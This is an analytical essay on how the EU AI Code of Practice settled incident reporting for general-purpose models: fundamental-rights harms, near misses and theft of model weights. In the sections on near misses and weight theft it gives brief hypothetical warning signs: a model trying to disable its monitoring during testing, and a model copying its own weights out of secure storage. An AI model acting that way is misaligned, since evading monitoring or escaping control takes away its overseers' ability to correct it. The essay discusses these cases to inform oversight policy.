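# What civil society and AI safety groups asked of the EU's incident reporting rules for general-purpose AI

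## The reporting duty and how the Code was written

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which are large models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into their own products.

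The heaviest duties in that chapter fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission (the EU's executive) describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and contrasted this with the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the detailed rules had in mind. One company can have several models above the threshold, which weakens the contrast.

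These providers must, among other things, report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act covers this duty in one sub-paragraph, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts drafted the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, while rights groups, AI safety groups and the companies pressed for different versions.

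### A duty for models, a definition for systems

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because the duty includes tracking, a provider cannot simply wait for complaints to arrive.

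Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of four harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The two provisions do not quite fit together, because the definition covers AI systems while the duty falls on companies that make models. Suppose a software firm builds a medical advice app on another company's model, the app recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient dies. That is plainly an incident of an AI system. The software firm will probably learn of it first. The model's provider may hear weeks later or never, and may argue that the firm's own instructions to the model were at fault. There may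 also be no AI system for the definition to apply to if thieves copy a model, or if it does something alarming in a laboratory before anyone has built a product on it.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, helps somewhat. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This wording refers to the model itself and covers its development as well as its use. But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and cannot create duties by themselves. "Causes" is also arguably narrower than "directly or indirectly leads to", so a provider could cite the recital to argue for less reporting as easily as a campaigner could cite it to argue for more.

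The Act is also inexact about timing. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. It also doesn't tie the reporting period to the severity of the incident, as the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* does for high-risk AI systems (the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring).

Later rule-making has not filled these gaps. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers high-risk systems and does not address Article 55(1)(c). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amends dozens of provisions of the Act but leaves Articles 3(49) and 55 unchanged. Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both a model and a high-risk system based on it must, with some exceptions, report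 the system's serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The classification rules for such systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so few reports will go to the AI Office this way before then.

All of which left the Code as the place where someone had to decide what a model provider reports, and when.

### A voluntary way to meet a binding duty

Article 55(1)(c) applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) exists, providers may rely on the Code to show compliance. A provider that relies on neither the Code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

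The EU used a code mostly because it was faster. European standards bodies would normally write this sort of detail, but Soder and Prović explain that this can take years, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025. They also think the Code is less optional than "voluntary" suggests, because companies that don't follow it may face closer scrutiny and because it is a good guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

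The European Parliament and Council describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the Code and follows it fully therefore has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but no guarantee. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves took effect, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

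Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI. Meta, which develops its own large models, declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only one of the Code's three chapters.

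That chapter, Safety and Security, contains the incident rules, so xAI has promised as much on incident reporting as any other signatory. Many of the full signatories have promised less than the list suggests, because the chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how widely the incident rules apply. It matters more whether the leading companies have signed, and Meta notably has not. Meta must still report to the AI Office on any of its models that fall under Article 55, but it has not agreed to the Code's account of what those reports involve.

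### Eleven months, three drafts

The AI Office opened a public consultation in the summer of 2024. The European Commission (2024) invited submissions from everyone with relevant expertise, "particularly" civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics. The consultation had received 427 submissions when it closed on 18 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session for the Code on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). The Commission later put the number of participants at over 1,000.

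Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake, and also sought a mix of genders and countries. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered, respectively, how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Incident reporting went to the governance group, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs.

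Participants could comment in working group meetings or in writing. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, model providers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of these with the other participants. Civil society had to wait longer for similar workshops. In March 2025, when the last drafting round had already begun, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentioned that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society organisations and downstream industry to additional workshops.

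Civil society outnumbered industry in the drafting process, but the providers had extra access and could refuse to sign the code. Industry made up roughly 20 percent of the participants. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli worried that the process disadvantaged companies, and warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy because companies could decline to sign it.

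Three kinds of participant matter most for the incident rules. Rights groups, such as the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe (CDT Europe) and the consumer organisation BEUC, care mainly about fundamental rights and consumer protection. Safety groups, such as The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, care mainly about severe harm from the most advanced AI. Providers wanted duties they considered workable and within the text of the Act. According to CSIS, civil society as a whole tried to make the obligations stricter and more detailed, while industry called them unfeasible or beyond what the Act requires.

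The drafting moved fast. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with comments due two weeks later, and drew 354 responses. The second followed on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline, and drew 336 responses over the Christmas holidays, with comments due by 15 January. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that a passage might be unchanged simply because they had not got to it yet, and that a suggestion they had taken up might still be dropped later. The second draft is therefore not a reliable guide to which of the November requests the chairs had accepted or rejected.

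The chairs had planned the third draft for mid-February, but it appeared on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to respond in writing. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May, but the final text appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the rules took effect.

### What the first draft left open

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) deliberately left out detail, and the chairs asked participants questions about what was missing. Measure 18, on serious incidents, is about a page long. Signatories would set up processes to identify, document and report serious incidents and near misses (cases in which a serious incident could have happened but did not). They would also decide in advance which corrective measures they might take, and when. Boxes of open questions appear around these two commitments.

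The chairs began with the mismatch between model and system. They asked whether the Code should borrow Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems, or use one better suited to general-purpose models. Borrowing it would protect the Code from accusations of inventing new law and would carry over all four harms, including breaches of fundamental rights. A purpose-built definition could cover things that happen to a model outside any product, but it could also omit some of what Article 3(49) covers, so every faction had a reason to care about the choice.

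Next the chairs asked under what conditions a model has "indirectly led" to an incident. For example, a fraudster might use a model to write a convincing letter from a bank, and a pensioner might lose their life savings as a result. The model worked as designed, and both people made decisions between its output and the harm. If "indirectly" covers every harm in which a model's output played some part, the provider of a popular model would have more incidents than it could ever report. Limiting it to harms that follow from a fault in the model would exclude most deliberate misuse, including much of what the safety groups worry about. The draft asked signatories to report incidents only "as far as they originate from" their models, but it did not explain what "originate" meant.

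In their remaining questions, the chairs asked which corrective measures a provider could take after an incident, whether the Code should specify when each is appropriate, and what providers of open-weight models can do. These providers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so they can fix the next version but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. The chairs also asked whether any technical standards could help automate or streamline reports to the AI Office.

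The second draft addressed at least one of the providers' worries by adding that reporting an incident "does not constitute an admission of wrongdoing". CSIS took this as an attempt to calm fears about liability and reputation. The addition took nothing away from civil society and safety groups, and it probably helped them, since a company that expects to be sued over its own report has a strong reason to conclude that no incident took place.

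### Who said what, and how much of it is public

The public record of the answers is incomplete. Comments went in through online surveys and meetings, and some organisations published their submissions on their websites. For the summer consultation, these include the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024), the copyright reform association COMMUNIA and the privacy think tank CIPL (2024). The Dutch organisation ALLAI published its comments on the first draft as *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). These examples are a small fraction of the 427 submissions and the responses to two surveys, each of which drew well over 300.

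The consultation form told respondents that their contributions "may be made publicly available" and promised a summary based on aggregated data. EU Reporter's *Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes place* reports that the AI Office presented initial results at the opening session, with publication due that autumn. It is unclear whether a full summary ever appeared. The drafts give the number of responses and thank people for them, but do not break down who wanted what. Malta's data protection authority, IDPC (2025), describes a more detailed report, published by the Commission in May 2025, on two other AI Act consultations. It analyses the responses to each of 88 questions.

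The researcher Robert Gorwa asked the Commission for all the consultation submissions on 8 January 2025, in a public exchange of letters titled *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission extended its deadline to 19 February and then missed it. Gorwa narrowed the request to 22 documents from model providers and pointed out that everyone who used the online survey had agreed to possible publication. After reminders, the Commission sent two more replies, with 5 and 14 attachments. The website that hosts the exchange lists the outcome as unknown.

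Without the submissions, outsiders cannot count the respondents who wanted a wider definition of a serious incident, or trace a change between drafts to the comment that prompted it. Even when a later draft matches a group's published demand, the demand may not have caused the change. The companies' arguments are harder to reconstruct than those of advocacy groups, which have good reason to publish what they ask for, whereas a provider could make its case in a workshop whose minutes went only to other participants.

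## Whether harm to fundamental rights should count

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four harms, one of which is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A model could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, for example by revealing people's medical records or marking down job applicants because of their ethnicity. The Code's drafters had to decide how hard a provider should look for such harm.

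The Code's incident rules deal with harm that has already happened, while its list of systemic risks determines what a signatory must assess before releasing a model and monitor afterwards. Rights groups wrote far more about the list than about the incident rules, and demands about the two are easy to confuse.

### What changed between the second and third drafts

Under the European Commission's second draft, signatories accepted the Act's full definition of a serious incident but would focus their efforts on incidents that are "more feasible to identify". The draft's examples were death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to property or the environment, which is everything in the definition except breaches of fundamental rights. These were only examples, and a provider that came across a rights breach would still have had to report it, but it had little reason to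 look for one.

The same draft did list "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the five risks that every signatory had to assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. It listed privacy breaches, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only as additional risks to consider.

In March 2025 the chairs reversed both choices. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* restored rights breaches to the incident rules and gave them a reporting deadline. In their note on the changes, the chairs wrote that "a number of stakeholders", whom they did not name, had objected to the focus on easily identifiable incidents. But the draft also moved discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of optional ones, which also included privacy.

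So when the rights groups protested in late March, the incident rules already covered fundamental rights. Their complaint was about the list.

### CDT Europe's argument from the incident duty

CDT Europe connected the two in a paper of 18 March 2025, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*. It argued that the legislators clearly meant the rules for models to cover fundamental rights, because the Act obliges providers to document and report serious incidents, which include infringements of those rights. Since the Code's job is to spell out those rules, CDT Europe concluded that it cannot leave providers free to ignore risks to the same rights. CDT Europe also pointed to Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, and found it "perplexing" that the same neglect should be acceptable in a code.

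The argument fails if it is meant to show a strict contradiction. A duty to report an accident does not imply a duty to have predicted it. The two lists also need not match, because a single death is a serious incident, while a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale". The same reasoning would put property damage on the risk list, since serious harm to property is also a reportable incident, but CDT Europe did not draw that conclusion.

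A more modest version of the argument is convincing, because the incident duty includes tracking, and companies mostly track what they are set up to measure. The chairs made a similar point in a proposed recital to the third draft, and the recital survives in the final Code. They warned that information about an incident is often scattered or lost by the time a provider hears of it, so tracking has to start earlier. If that is right, a company that has never assessed its model for discrimination will struggle to report it.

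### Why the drafters narrowed the risk list

The drafters' main reason was the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects in areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The drafters read the first condition as excluding risks that older and weaker models also pose, such as discrimination.

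The Act's lead negotiators rejected this reading in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, in late March. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) agreed with them that a systemic risk can also arise simply because huge numbers of people use a model. CDT Europe added that risks to rights do grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but could be more prejudiced against it.

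The drafters' reading fits the wording better. A model's reach can help make a risk's impact significant, but the definition still requires the risk to be linked to the model's capabilities. The negotiators' account of what they intended carries political weight, but they adopted that definition. However, the drafters applied their filter inconsistently. Weaker models can also help with cyberattacks and manipulation, yet both stayed on the mandatory list, presumably because better models make them worse. The dialect research suggests that better models can also make discrimination worse.

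Their other legal reason was that risks to rights are "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or through other laws. CDT Europe went through these one by one:

- **The AI Act's rules for AI systems.** Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk, so these rules offer little. The maker of a high-risk product must deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or information, which may exclude bias inside someone else's model.
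- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** It is relevant to privacy, but regulators decide case by case whether a trained model falls under it.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights binds only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to a short list of designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights at all.

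This is the strongest part of the paper. The drafters' answer is most convincing on privacy, because data protection law covers at least some of what model providers do. For discrimination, the drafters relied mostly on the rules for high-risk systems, which will have little effect before December 2027.

The drafters also had a practical motive. In a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 16 organisations and individuals responded to the argument that the Code should build on safety frameworks many companies already use. They said that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The criticism is fair, and it also helps to explain the drafters' choice, because adding these risks would have meant new work for nearly every company whose signature the Commission wanted. Lazaro Cabrera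 and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop for civil society on 24 March spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. Even Caroli, who had worried in her CSIS analysis about losing the companies, evidently thought this concession went too far.

### Few of the demands concerned incidents

The published papers contain almost no requests about incident reporting. The chairs had asked participants several open questions about it, but CDT Europe's detailed comments on the first draft, sent in December 2024, contained no requests on the subject. The group wanted a broader entry on discrimination, without the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal", and new entries for privacy, mass surveillance and sexual abuse images. It also wanted providers to give more documentation to the companies that build on their models, and it commented on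 open-source development.

Other groups had similar priorities. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for "fundamental rights violations at scale" to be explicitly listed as a systemic risk. When the third draft made the assessment of such risks optional, CAIDP called this "UNACCEPTABLE". BEUC saw little room for substantial changes by then, and limited *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) to two main subjects, transparency and the risk list. Neither the joint letter nor the negotiators' letter mentions incident reporting.

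ALLAI asked for "broad impact" on fundamental rights to be put on the risk list. It also wanted accessible channels through which members of the public could report systemic risks or significant incidents, for example if they noticed that a model had begun to deceive them or had become unexpectedly persuasive.

The groups had good reason to concentrate on the list. Under the third draft, a provider had to define an unacceptable level for each risk on the mandatory list, and outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. Listing a risk therefore brought scrutiny before release, while the incident rules require a report after someone has been harmed. But the focus on the list also means that the named rights groups don't deserve credit for the return of rights breaches to the incident rules, which someone requested in a meeting or a non-public submission.

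### The critics disagreed about weapons

Rights groups and safety groups both wanted a stricter Code, but they worried about different risks. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe argued that there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the existing risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considered "loss of control" a vague idea with little evidence. Bias was well documented but came last on the draft's list of risks. CDT Europe called this order "backwards" and wanted the drafters to start with the least speculative risks or to make clear that the order meant nothing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, worried in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that better-evidenced risks would get too few resources.

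Safety groups put these same severe risks first. A catastrophe can deserve attention before there is much evidence that it is likely, especially if that evidence would come only from the catastrophe itself. CDT Europe accepted that severity matters as well as likelihood, so the disagreement was largely about how much weight to give a severe harm of unknown probability. CDT Europe was also judging the evidence on the models of late 2024, and its conclusion should be checked before it is applied to later ones.

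The two camps could still work together. The safety group The Future Society and the think tank Pour Demain both signed the joint letter in March. The signatories wanted risks to rights added to the list but did not ask for weapons or loss of control to be removed. There is even less conflict over incident reporting, because although providers have to choose which risks to study most closely, having to report a known case of discrimination takes very little effort away from investigating a cyberattack.

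### What the final Code requires

The final incident rules fully cover fundamental rights. Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must report within 15 days an infringement of obligations that protect those rights. Suspecting a link to its model "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report, so the signatory cannot wait for a court to confirm the link.

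The Code names four specified risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Neither discrimination nor privacy is among them, although the entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. Signatories must also compile a longer list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images, then analyse them and decide which are systemic. One of the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk is that it be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the drafters' filter still applies. A provider must now consider discrimination, but it may conclude that the risk is not systemic and assess it no further.

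ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a response to the final text, was more positive about this than the wording seems to justify. ALLAI welcomed the end of the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks and wrote that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary. Removing the optional list is a real gain, but a distinction remains, because the four specified risks skip the filter that all the others have to pass. ALLAI was unhappy that providers decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable, and thought the Code took in few views from outside industry. It described the incident deadlines without criticising them.

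The chairs responsible for the chapter wanted to narrow the duties further. In a statement accompanying the final text, they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties for these models apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Taken literally, that could exclude many rights breaches from incident reporting as well. Article 55(1)(c) contains no such limit, since it refers to serious incidents without requiring that they come from a systemic risk.

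### Will a provider notice?

Suppose a recruitment firm uses a signatory's model to build a tool that ranks CVs, and the tool consistently marks down applicants from one ethnic minority. This harm is much harder to recognise than a death. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the employer sees a plausible ranking. The pattern appears only when someone compares many results by applicants' ethnicity, which the model's provider usually doesn't know. The provider would also have to judge whether the difference in treatment breaks the law.

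The Code's duty to monitor a model after release covers only the systemic risks the provider has identified. If the provider has excluded discrimination from those risks, it has no duty under that measure to watch for it. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that doesn't look for discrimination may never trigger it. Signatories are also supposed to use information about past incidents when they compile their list of risks, and a provider that has found no discrimination has less reason to list it.

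The incident rules give some protection against this. A signatory must review sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, whatever is on its risk list. It must also help users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, where these exist. This partly meets ALLAI's request. These measures should work reasonably well for leaked personal data or sexual abuse images, which victims, journalists and researchers can recognise from a single example, but they will probably work badly for discrimination that nobody outside the company can see.

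Monitoring users more closely to detect discrimination would create privacy problems, because a provider might have to read private conversations in its logs and guess at people's ethnicity or health. Testing the model for bias before and after release avoids most of these problems, and providers would have had to do this kind of testing if discrimination had been listed among the specified risks.

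## Whether to report near misses and warning signs

An example of a near miss is a chatbot recommending a fatal dose and a pharmacist catching the mistake before anyone is hurt. A warning sign is evidence that a systemic risk may be about to materialise, such as a model trying to switch off its monitoring software during a laboratory test. Neither counts as a serious incident under the Act, because neither involves any of the four harms in its definition. The drafters changed their minds several times about whether providers should report such events to the AI Office anyway.

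### How the wording changed between drafts

The first draft had the broadest reporting provisions. Signatories would have reported near misses to the AI Office on the same terms as serious incidents. Under Sub-Measure 20.4, they would also have notified the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise", even if no incident or near miss had occurred. The chairs asked participants what would count as a strong reason, which was a fair question because the wording combines a high standard of evidence ("strong reason") with a very low threshold of likelihood ("might").

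The second draft only "encouraged" signatories to report near misses, in line with any AI Office guidance. The chairs presented this as resolving an inconsistency in the first draft, whose main commitment mentioned only serious incidents while the more detailed text below it also mentioned near misses. They could instead have resolved it by adding near misses to the main commitment, which would have been stronger.

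The second draft dropped the detailed provisions of Sub-Measure 20.4 but still mentioned notifying the AI Office of "substantial systemic risks where appropriate". The third draft, which the chairs wrote and the European Commission published, dropped those words too. The chairs didn't explain either cut in their notes on the notification rules.

The third draft made reporting near misses compulsory again, but only for signatories that had a serious incident. Their report on that incident would have to include "any known near-misses" in which a similar incident had almost happened earlier.

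Measure II.9.2 of the same draft provided for a different kind of early warning. Within four weeks of telling the AI Office that a model would cross the computing threshold, a signatory would send an assessment that included any systemic risks likely to arise during development. Examples included a model autonomous enough to copy itself out of the company's systems, or AI making the company's researchers five times as productive. If significant risks of this kind arose, the signatory would update the assessment at later milestones. The draft also asked signatories to "consider" telling the AI Office about powerful models they used heavily inside the company but did not plan to sell in the EU. The final Code contains neither provision.

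### The case for early reports

Most responses to the drafts are not public, so it is hard to tell which safety groups asked for near-miss reporting, or how they worded the request. The joint letter that The Future Society signed in March 2025 did not mention incidents.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute co-wrote *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out. It asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing four systemic risks. One was to disclose incidents, near misses and security threats to "relevant stakeholders". Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, which put it among the three most highly rated measures, with risk assessments and outside audits before release. Nearly all the experts thought disclosure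 was technically feasible.

The survey is good evidence that experts wanted more disclosure, but weaker evidence that they wanted near-miss reporting. The experts rated near misses and actual incidents together, so someone who cared only about actual incidents could have agreed just as strongly. The ratings also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, which would bear the costs.

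CAIDP counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and asked the chairs to replace such language with firm requirements. Taken literally, this request would have made near-miss reporting compulsory, since it was one of the encouraged actions.

The best argument for reporting near misses and warning signs is that most incidents in dangerous industries harm nobody. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Wei and Heim don't claim that such ratios hold for AI, but if they roughly do, a regulator that receives reports only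 of harmful events will miss most of the evidence.

This matters most for the severe risks that safety groups worry about. A regulator can learn from a long series of discrimination cases, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Companies also see mainly their own near misses. If three providers each discover that the same trick gets past their safeguards, each may treat it as a minor local problem. An AI Office with all three reports would see that the industry shares the weakness.

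### The providers' objections

Two position papers in the German parliament's lobby register give the companies' side. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a joint response to the second draft by providers of general-purpose models. It is marked "confidential" and does not name the companies. The providers did not object to near-miss reporting, which was voluntary at that point. They asked that signatories have to investigate an incident only if there is a "reasonable suspicion" that their model was involved, and that signatories promise to consider future AI Office guidance rather than follow it. They also wanted the Code to separate measures that count towards legal compliance from extra measures that signatories are only encouraged to take.

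*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* names no author, but it takes the side of model providers throughout. Its summary asks the chairs to remove near-miss reporting and limit the rules to "confirmed serious incidents". Its detailed amendment is milder and would make any reporting beyond confirmed incidents voluntary, roughly as the second draft did. The paper argues that it is unclear what counts as a near miss, that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that companies should save their limited resources for those.

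The legal objection would have been strong against the first draft, since a near miss leads to none of the harms that define a serious incident. It is much weaker against the third draft, which the paper was about. The Act requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents". If a model contributes to a death after several similar near misses, those near misses are surely relevant. The Act's definition also does not contain the word "confirmed", and the final Code requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved.

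The argument about resources has the same problem. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm both the AI Office and the provider of a popular model, but the third draft asked only for near misses the provider already knew about, and only once there was an incident to report. This would add a few paragraphs to a document the provider has to write anyway.

The complaint about scope is the most convincing of the three. Deciding whether an incident was "close to occurring" takes judgement. The final Code's definition is even looser and covers any case where a serious incident "could have" happened, which arguably includes every dangerous answer that a user ignored. But the chairs could have narrowed the duty instead of deleting it, by limiting separate reports either to near misses that involved one of the four specified systemic risks or to those in which a major safeguard failed. Either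 limit would have excluded most of the trivial cases.

The paper also asked the chairs to delete Measure II.9.2, the early assessment of risks during development. It argued that an assessment at that stage would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading", because in most cases the company would not have finished training the model, let alone testing it. This objection has some merit, but warnings always rest on incomplete information, and the draft called only for forecasts and results that the company already had. An assessment made after the model was finished would also come too late to warn of any danger from developing it.

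### What other industries do about near misses

Practice in the nine industries gives some support to both sides. Wei and Heim found that governments generally require reporting only for severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. The consensus in the literature is that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they have caused no harm. On this evidence, the second draft, which "encouraged" such reporting, was closer to normal practice than the first, which required it.

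But voluntary systems work only if people trust them. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but does not regulate airlines itself. The reports carry no names, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. A similar NASA-run system for American railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

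Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help to run some of the other aviation schemes, barely exist in the AI industry. The EU has a further difficulty because the AI Office would receive the reports and also enforces the Act. Wei and Heim warn that voluntary reporting to a regulator will fail if companies fear fines. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code does not rule out the AI Office acting on what it reads. Merely encouraging companies to report near misses and warning signs would probably have produced few reports.

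Compulsory reporting has a weakness too, because companies read definitions in their own favour. Wei and Heim describe research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Reporting to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. A vague duty to report near misses would encourage the same behaviour, so supporters of such a duty should share the providers' concern about unclear scope.

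### A failed theft under the final Code

In the final Code, the chairs weakened the wording on near misses in incident reports. Instead of "any known near-misses", Measure 9.2 covers patterns that a signatory has detected while monitoring a released model and can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The chairs also did not restore the encouragement to report near misses separately. But near misses now play a larger part in a company's own risk management. The third draft listed serious incidents among the reasons for updating a Model Report, the document in which a company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the final Code adds near misses to that list.

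An example shows how much the AI Office would learn. Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to get into a signatory's network and try to steal the weights of its best released model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the company's safeguards. The security team notices and shuts the intruder out before any weights leave the network.

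After an attempted theft of model weights, the signatory must first decide whether the attempt failed. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor. If the intruder opened the files, the signatory may already have an exfiltration to report within five days, even if the intruder copied nothing. If the intruder never reached the storage, the attempt is a near miss and the signatory does not have to file an incident report.

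The signatory must also update its Model Report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". A company whose alarms worked as planned can plausibly decide that nothing has changed and send nothing. That would be harder to argue if an intruder had got past four of the company's five defences. The company would then have to repeat its full risk assessment, complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. The AI Office might therefore not hear about the attempt until months later.

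The attempt may also require the signatory to reassess its Safety and Security Framework, the company's general plan for managing systemic risk. The AI Office receives any new version of the Framework, but the signatory does not have to send it the assessment. This gap is serious if the intruder was after an unreleased model, because such a model may have no Model Report, and the Framework may then be the only way the AI Office learns of the attempt.

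A failed first attempt becomes part of an incident report only after a second attempt succeeds. Even then, the signatory can leave it out of the initial report, because that report covers only the first seven items on the Code's list and near misses are in the ninth.

Signatories are supposed to consider near misses involving "similar" models as well as their own, and a similar model may belong to a competitor. But the Code gives them no way to learn of a competitor's near misses unless the competitor publishes them or the AI Office passes them on, and the AI Office may not know about them either. Separate reports to the AI Office would have partly fixed this.

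Warning signs from testing are better covered. Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail. If a model tried to disable its monitoring in a test, that should appear in the Model Report. This addresses much of the concern behind Sub-Measure 20.4, although the AI Office may receive the information only when the model goes on sale. The AI Office may never learn of warning signs in a model that the company keeps for its own use.

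### Whether stolen weights are a serious incident

If the thieves do steal the weights, signatories must report it, because Measure 9.3 lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. "Self-exfiltration" means that a model copies itself out of secure storage. The Act's definition of a serious incident, however, does not mention theft, and in the days after a theft there may be no death, disrupted power station or other listed harm.

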